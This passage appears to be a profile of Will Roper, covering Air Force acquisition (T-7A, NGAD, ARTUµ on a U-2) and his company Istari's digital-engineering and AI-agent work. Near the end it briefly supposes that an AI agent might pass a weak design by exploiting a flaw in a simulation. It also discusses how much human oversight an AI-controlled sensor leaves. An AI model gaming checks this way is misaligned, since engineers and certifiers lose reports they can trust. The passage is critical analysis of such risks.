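The schedule is a fairer measure, and the T-7A is more than two years late, with some problems that were physical. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, reported that the escape system fell short of the minimum safety requirements for airworthiness certification, the official finding that an aircraft is safe to fly. It also found that in a high-speed ejection test in June 2024, a hose on the seat interfered with a switch and could have triggered the wrong ejection mode. Nobody had caught this problem in the computer design work. As of mid-2026, the jet also could not fly in the rain because its exterior panels did not seal properly.

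Missing data has done more damage to Roper's argument. Boeing did not require its suppliers to provide key information about parts whose failure could kill someone. An internal Air Force presentation seen by Breaking Defense therefore projected that the first 82 T-7s would fly with a "serious" airworthiness risk, the second-highest category. The missing information also makes it harder to know which parts each aircraft contains. A person with direct knowledge of the program told Breaking Defense that "the Air Force has no digital anything for the T-7", although digital engineering was supposed to give everyone one reliable record of the aircraft.

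Boeing's digital models seem to have worked where the company controlled the design, but to have helped much less with suppliers, safety equipment and a disagreement over what data Boeing owed under its contract. Rodney Stevens, the official in charge of the Air Force's training aircraft, said the digital tools sped up the design and helped Boeing make parts that fit. He also said gaps in safety data were common in other programs.

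The T-7A received approval for production in May 2026. The Air Force expects to have 14 aircraft ready for training in fall 2027 and the first new pilots flying them in spring 2028. Testing will continue after production starts, and Stevens told Janes (2026) that his office was prepared to modify aircraft already built if the tests revealed a problem. In 2019 Roper had criticized the Air Force for this same practice of committing to an aircraft before knowing whether it worked.

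### The secret fighter and the Digital Century Series

On September 15, 2020, Roper revealed that a full-scale demonstrator for Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD), the program for a successor to the F-22 fighter, had already flown and had "broken a lot of records". He was answering skeptics who had told him that digital methods might suit a simple trainer but not an advanced combat aircraft. He did not say which records the demonstrator had broken, who had built it or when it had flown.

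The announced NGAD demonstrator was not necessarily an early version of the final aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Next-Generation Air Dominance Program* (2020) explains that a prototype is an early example of a finished product, while a demonstrator may test only one or two technologies. Northrop's Tacit Blue, a stealthy demonstrator of the 1980s, never led to an aircraft that looked like it. The NGAD demonstrator might even have been an older airframe carrying new equipment.

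Roper had not started the work either. Aviation Week's *The Nearly Decade-long Story That Led To NGAD Flight Demonstrator* traces it to DARPA, which began a program in fiscal 2015 to fly two experimental aircraft, one for the Navy's needs and one for the Air Force's. In 2025 DARPA disclosed that its experimental aircraft had first flown in 2019 and 2022. The one that flew in 2019 is probably the demonstrator Roper announced, in which case its development began about three years before he arrived.

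The Air Force had been planning NGAD as one large, expensive fighter that could do everything. Roper changed it into a collection of technologies and aircraft, and planned spending over five years fell from $13.2 billion to $6.1 billion. In October 2019 he added the Digital Century Series, a plan for buying fighters. Its name referred to the F-100 and its successors, which the Air Force had introduced every few years in the 1950s and 1960s.

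Roper wanted the Air Force to buy perhaps 75 fighters of one type, retire them after about 15 years and have the next type ready, rather than buy 1,500 and maintain them for 30 years. The Air Force would own the design, so different companies could design, build and maintain the aircraft. He wanted to end a system in which companies accepted losses on design work because winning the contract brought decades of profitable repairs and upgrades. Frequent competitions would also keep designers in practice and let new firms in.

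Roper estimated in his essay that each type would cost 18 percent more to develop and 25 percent more to produce. Spending on modifications would fall by 81 percent and on operations and support by 49 percent. The total over 30 years would be about 10 percent lower. The Air Force would therefore pay more at the start and save much later, and a moderate overrun in development could cancel those savings.

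Aboulafia thought the overrun would be enormous. The demonstrator had reportedly cost about $1.7 billion, but he argued that turning such an aircraft into a usable weapon would take another $10 billion to $20 billion and at least ten years. The F-22 took twelve years to go from its prototype's first flight to the first deliveries, and the F-35 took almost ten. The F-15 and F-16, which predated computer-aided design, took two and five years, so computers had not shortened the wait. In his view, spending that much every few years for 75 aircraft would make no sense.

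Later events support him about time and, so far, about money. The Air Force never bought a Digital Century Series. In March 2025 President Trump announced that Boeing would build a single main fighter, the F-47, and the Air Force plans to buy at least 185. Boeing was making test aircraft by July 2026 and expects the first flight in 2028 (Stassis, 2026, *F-47 program producing test aircraft, on schedule for 2028 flight*). That flight would come eight years after Roper's announcement, and the aircraft would enter service later still. Funding for fiscal 2026 and the request for 2027 together exceed $8 billion.

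Some of Roper's approach survived. NGAD is still a family of aircraft, with drones that will accompany the F-47, and the fighter's modular design is meant to accept new technology. *How The Groundwork For F-47 Flight Testing Is Being Laid* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force Test Center also plans to combine real flights with digital testing. General Dale White, who oversees the program, said it had entered full development with "unprecedented maturity". The early work may well explain that, but the details are secret and the F-47 has not flown.

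### Start-ups and the departure letter

Roper also tried to make the Air Force a workable customer for small technology companies. At "pitch days", founders presented their products to officials and could leave with a one-page contract, with the first installment paid the same day. AFVentures, which ran much of this effort, awarded companies almost $800 million in fiscal 2020, including for work on flying cars, according to Wilson (2020), in *Acquisition chief calls for disruptive agility, new digital paradigm*. Quick payment solved a problem for firms that could not wait months for a first check. But it did not give them a place in the long-term budget, so a company with a successful product could still fall into the valley of death.

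On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, Roper published *Bending the Spoon*, a sequel to his essay with 14 principles for digital programs. In it, he declared that NGAD, the new intercontinental missile, the B-52 engines and new wings for the A-10 attack aircraft had met his standard. In a parting letter the same day, he urged the Air Force to keep taking risks on new technology to stay ahead of China. He listed rapid prototyping, digital engineering and AI among his achievements, as well as the repair of some inherited "genetic defects", including the troubled KC-46 tanker and the country's dependence on Russian rockets (Defense Daily's *In Departure Letter, Air Force Acquisition Chief Urges Continuance of Risk Taking*).

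## An AI system on a U-2, then Istari, 2020–2026

A month before Roper left office, the Air Force let an AI system control the radar of a U-2 spy plane. ARTUµ, named after the Star Wars robot R2-D2, flew from Beale Air Force Base in California on December 15, 2020. An Air Force laboratory had built it from MuZero, an algorithm that learns to play games without knowing the rules in advance. DeepMind, the AI company that created MuZero, had no part in the project and learned of it from the press, according to Kahn's *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (2020).

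The laboratory trained ARTUµ through a simulated game in which it gained points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the enemy shot down the U-2. ARTUµ went through more than half a million simulated training runs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*.

The flight was a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike. ARTUµ needed the radar to find missile launchers, and the pilot needed it to watch for hostile aircraft. ARTUµ decided how to divide the radar between the two tasks, and the pilot could not override it. Roper had promised in 2017 that humans would always be in the loop, but no human was in the loop for this decision. The pilot still flew the aircraft, and ARTUµ had no access to other systems. In a Popular Mechanics article quoted in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020), Roper compared this arrangement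 to a breaker box.

In the same article, Roper called ARTUµ "the mission commander", as The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time* reported. The pilot, whom the Air Force identified only by the call sign Vudu, gave a more accurate account, describing ARTUµ's role as "very narrow" and saying he was "still very much the pilot in command".

The flight showed that software trained in simulation could run a real sensor through one scripted mission. The Air Force did not announce how many launchers ARTUµ found or how well a human operator would have done. A single flight also cannot show how the system would cope with jamming or decoys. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, told Breaking Defense that the announcement gave too little detail to tell what limits the AI had worked under.

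The Air Force called this the first time AI had flown as a working crew member on a military aircraft. The War Zone added "at least publicly", and noted that an Avenger drone had recently flown a mock search mission using an "autonomy engine" built with DARPA software. So the claim holds only if AI that shares an aircraft with a pilot is counted separately from AI that controls a drone.

Roper argued that failing to use AI fully would cede "decision advantage" to America's adversaries. He conceded that AI was still too easy to trick for the Air Force to build fully autonomous aircraft, and that pilots provided extra assurance. But he expected that to change soon for cheap drones, and said the NGAD fighter would almost certainly carry an AI copilot (Hitchens, 2020, *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready*).

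Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, told Kahn that deciding at "machine speed" makes human oversight meaningless. He also pointed out that the reconnaissance had helped select targets for the simulated strike. ARTUµ controlled no weapons, and a person may still have had to approve each target. Sharkey's objection is strongest when that person has only seconds to check the machine's work.

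Later tests went much further. DARPA's AI agents flew a real fighter jet through close-range maneuvers in late 2022, according to Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*. Fortune (2024) reported that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an F-16 in May 2024 while AI flew it in a mock dogfight.

### From a racing team to a company

Near the end of his time at the Air Force, Roper visited McLaren, the British Formula 1 team. "They don't win with a race car," he later told C4ISRNET (2024). "They win with a race car building process." McLaren had connected the many programs it used to design a car and simulate its performance, so that much of the work ran automatically. Roper wanted to do the same for aircraft, and the visit gave him the idea of certifying one digitally.

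Roper founded Istari in May 2022 with Chris Benson, who became chief technology officer. Benson, an engineer, had worked with him on linking the Air Force's digital models. The company revealed its work in February 2023. It had raised $13 million in seed money from investors including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to Istari Digital's *Will Roper’s Istari, Inc. emerges from stealth mode to transform digital engineering*. The company also claimed nine government and commercial contracts in its first nine months, but did not name the customers.

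Aerospace was harder than racing. Roper told C4ISRNET that developing a race car may take hundreds of software tools, while an advanced military system can take thousands. The tools belong to different companies, which don't want to put their designs on someone else's network, and some of the data is classified. Roper said Istari spent roughly its first year working out how to handle these problems.

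### How the software works

Istari's software is meant to connect engineering models where they are, without copying them all into one database. Istari Digital (2026) describes this as treating data as "a place to compute rather than a file to move".

Suppose an aircraft maker wants to know whether a supplier's new landing gear would survive a hard landing. On the company's description, the process would go roughly like this:

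1. The supplier keeps its model of the landing gear on its own computers, behind its own firewall, and connects Istari's software to it.
2. The supplier sets rules for who may use the model and how. It might let the aircraft maker calculate loads without seeing the detailed design.
3. An approved engineer, or an approved program, sends in the aircraft's weight and landing speed.
4. The model runs on the supplier's side and returns the load on the gear.
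5. The software records who made the request and which version of the model produced the answer, so that an auditor can trace it.
6. If the supplier changes the design, the software can run the same check again automatically.

Today an engineer typically emails the supplier, waits for a file and copies numbers out of it. Roper says experts have to act as "human APIs" (an API is the interface one program uses to request data from another). Software developers solved a similar problem years ago with shared repositories that record every change to the code and automatic tests that run after each change. Roper describes his product as that experience "across guarded firewalls".

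The approach could help with one of the T-7A trainer's problems, missing safety data from suppliers. A supplier may be more willing to answer questions about a part than to hand over its design. But someone still has to write that access into the contract, which Boeing had not done.

A supplier that keeps its model in-house can still reveal details of the design through the answers it gives. A competitor who could request loads for thousands of landing speeds and weights might work out a lot about the design. The problem is worse with classified models, because the answer to an unclassified question may be classified. The supplier's rules therefore have to cover combinations of questions as well as single ones, and somebody who understands the design has to write them.

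### Certifying an aircraft from models

Istari's most ambitious project is Flyer Øne, named after the Wright brothers' aircraft. Istari aims to use evidence from computer models to get permission to fly an aircraft, then build it and check whether the models were right. The permission, called a Military Flight Release, allows a particular aircraft to fly within stated limits. It is narrower than certification of a whole design for regular service.

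Normally a program builds an aircraft, tests it and submits the data to the airworthiness authority. Flyer Øne would submit data from models and simulations instead. Engineers already use calculations to satisfy many individual safety requirements, but they usually support those calculations with physical tests. In Breaking Defense's *Istari unveils Lockheed partnership in hopes of digitally certifying aircraft* (2024), Roper said that nobody had ever "digitally certified anything in aviation", meaning that nobody had accepted models alone as sufficient proof.

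An authority would need good reasons to accept them. Engineers divide the job into three parts:

- **Verification** checks that the software solves its equations correctly.
- **Validation** compares the model's predictions with measurements from real hardware.
- **Uncertainty quantification** estimates how far off a prediction could be.

The last of these often determines whether a prediction is useful. Suppose a model predicts that a hard landing will load the landing gear to 80 percent of its strength. If the model's loads could be 5 percent too low, the true figure is at most 84 percent, so the gear should hold and the prediction would justify a flight. If they could be 30 percent too low, the figure could reach 104 percent and the gear might break, so the same prediction would not justify a flight.

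Those error estimates come from past tests, so they are most reliable for aircraft similar to ones that have already flown. An authority would also need to know that the aircraft as built matched the model, down to its suppliers' parts. A model can only reveal problems that somebody thought to include, and engineers can easily leave out a fault like the one in the T-7A's ejection-seat hose.

Istari often cites Formula 1 as proof that the idea works. In its first announcement of Flyer Øne, the company claimed that racing teams design more than 30,000 digital cars a season and "confidently certify" their performance and safety, although most are never built. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because teams race real cars every week or two and can correct their models from the results. A new military aircraft has no such data before its first flight. The sport's governing body also still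 requires physical crash tests.

### Flyer Øne: money, dates and results

The Air Force awarded Istari the contract in September 2023. It was worth $19.1 million and ran to December 22, 2025, according to the notice published by Defense Daily. The Air Force had opened the work to competition but received only one offer. The contract covered both the digital flight release and physical tests to check it.

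In August 2024 Istari revealed that its partner was Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, and that the aircraft would be a modified X-56A. Skunk Works had built this experimental drone in 2013, and the Air Force and NASA had used it for research. The changes included new landing gear, new cameras, and replacements for obsolete parts.

The X-56A was a sensible place to start, though much easier to certify than a new design. Engineers had already simulated it extensively and compared the results with real flights. Roper acknowledged this advantage, saying the project could succeed because "we're not extrapolating so far that people won't believe the models". He also noted that the Air Force could accept more risk with a drone because nobody is on board. Even complete success would therefore not show how far the method extends to new aircraft, especially piloted ones.

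The project had passed its critical design review, the check that a design is ready to build. Roper expected certification by the end of 2024 and a first flight within a year after that.

The certification did not come on time. In August 2025, Istari Digital (2025) announced another $9 million for the project and still described the first digitally certified aircraft as a goal. The addition brought the contract to $28.1 million and moved its expected completion to July 30, 2026, according to Polygon Journal's *US Air Force adds $9M to X-56A digital certification project*.

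Istari reported that its team had built automated tools to check the X-56A's predicted performance against its requirements, and had mapped a "virtual flight envelope", the range of conditions in which the model predicts the aircraft can fly safely. The extra money was for better ways of comparing the models with data from flight and ground tests. An airworthiness authority would want such comparisons, but the 2025 funding suggests that the existing evidence was not yet enough.

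Roper's tone had also changed. In 2023 the company had called physical prototyping "far too slow and expensive", though Roper cautioned that digital engineering would not make mistakes disappear. In 2025 he said Flyer Øne "isn't about ending the physical" and promised earlier insight into certification, which would lead to better designs. This goal is more modest and more plausible. An engineer who learns from a model that a design will fail a safety rule saves time, even if the certification authority still requires a test flight.

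In February 2026 Istari listed Flyer Øne under "Proven Results" but said only that it "is trailblazing digital certification". The July deadline has since passed, apparently without any public announcement of a flight release or a flight. Istari may have achieved more than it has announced, but the project's central claim remains unproven.

### Linking the rest of the military

Istari's other government contracts mostly involve connecting models, which may be a better business than certifying aircraft. The first large one, Model One, began in June 2024. It was supposed to link models and simulations across the Air Force so that planners could see how different weapons would work together in a war. Schmidt spoke of creating "a virtual military".

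Istari Digital (2024) announced Model One as a $15 million contract. The official notice, which Defense Daily also published, lists $9.1 million and a completion date of June 17, 2026. The Air Force negotiated with Istari alone, without competing bids. The larger figure may include money from elsewhere, but the company did not itemize it. Istari later said the project "broke down barriers" to working across security levels, but did not report how many models it had connected or how much time users had saved.

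In December 2025, the Pentagon chose Istari for the Mission Engineering Automation Testbed. Mission engineering means working out which combination of ships, aircraft, sensors and weapons can accomplish a military task. The testbed is meant to automate much of that analysis and connect simulations with exercises involving real people and equipment. Its sponsors include DARPA and the testing office DOT&E.

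The project could be worth up to $50 million, according to NSTXL's *Mission Engineering Is Becoming the Bottleneck* (2026), but that includes later phases the Pentagon may never order. So far the government has committed $8.6 million for work through December 7, 2026, according to contract data from HigherGov (2025). That order formally went to NSTXL, which manages the agreement, so Istari's share may be smaller.

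Industry Øne followed in February 2026, also for $8.6 million, and applies the software to the arms industry. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force and Istari Digital unveil Industry Øne* lists fifteen participating organizations, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, GE Aerospace, Rolls-Royce, Blue Origin and the laboratory itself, where Roper used to work.

Industry Øne is probably the best test of the product so far, because several participants compete with one another and each has its own tools and secrets. If they keep using the software after the Air Force stops paying them to take part, Istari will have solved a real problem. The announcement covers only the participants' plans.

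### AI agents

Istari began as a digital engineering company and now calls itself an "agentic AI infrastructure company". An AI agent is a system that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps. In engineering, an agent might change a part, run the supplier's load model, read the result and try again. The agent would need permission to use that model, and Istari's software already manages such permissions.

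In October 2025 Istari bought Dgraph, the company behind a graph database, which stores the connections between items along with the items themselves. Such a database is well suited to finding which requirements, simulations and test results an engineer must revisit after changing one bolt. An AI agent would need the same information.

Istari hired Mark Ryland in May 2026 to lead its AI work. Ryland had spent 14 years at Amazon Web Services, the last eight in security. Roper said in the announcement that the hard problem was making agents safe to operate across security boundaries and between organizations that cannot easily share data, not "building smarter agents" (Istari Digital's *Former AWS Chief Solutions Architect for the Worldwide Public Sector*, 2026).

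This view makes sense in defense, where a contractor can buy a capable model from an AI company but can't let it search a rival's designs or move classified data to an unclassified network. An agent's mistakes can also do more harm than a person's, because it can make thousands of requests in the time a person makes one. As with ARTUµ's breaker box, Roper's solution is to decide in advance what the AI may access and block everything else.

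But controlling access solves only part of the problem. An agent with every proper permission can still misunderstand its instructions, or pass a weak design because it found a flaw in the simulation. A record of its actions helps people find such errors afterward, if they check it. Roper also has a commercial interest here, because his company sells a solution to the problem he identifies as the hard one.

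### Other roles and the commercial interest

While running Istari, Roper has also been a professor at Georgia Tech and a member of the Defense Innovation Board, which he joined five months after founding the company. The launch announcement also described him as an adviser to the consulting firm McKinsey. Istari's 2026 announcements identify him only as its chief executive and a former assistant secretary, so it is unclear whether he still holds any of these other roles.

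In office, Roper told the Air Force that digital engineering was the future, most fully in *There Is No Spoon*. He now sells it software for that purpose, so he has a clear commercial interest in the idea. The four government projects come to about $54 million in announced commitments, more than four times Istari's seed money. The company described Model One as a contract from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, through a small-business program that the service had started in 2018, when Roper ran acquisition.

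None of this shows that he did anything improper. He had been out of government for more than a year when he founded Istari, and he was promoting these ideas before he had a company to profit from them. A single bidder may only mean that few firms could do the work. But most public claims about how well the software performs come from Roper and Istari, and the Air Force has published little to check them against. The service did not immediately comment when Breaking Defense asked in 2024 about the potential for digital certification.
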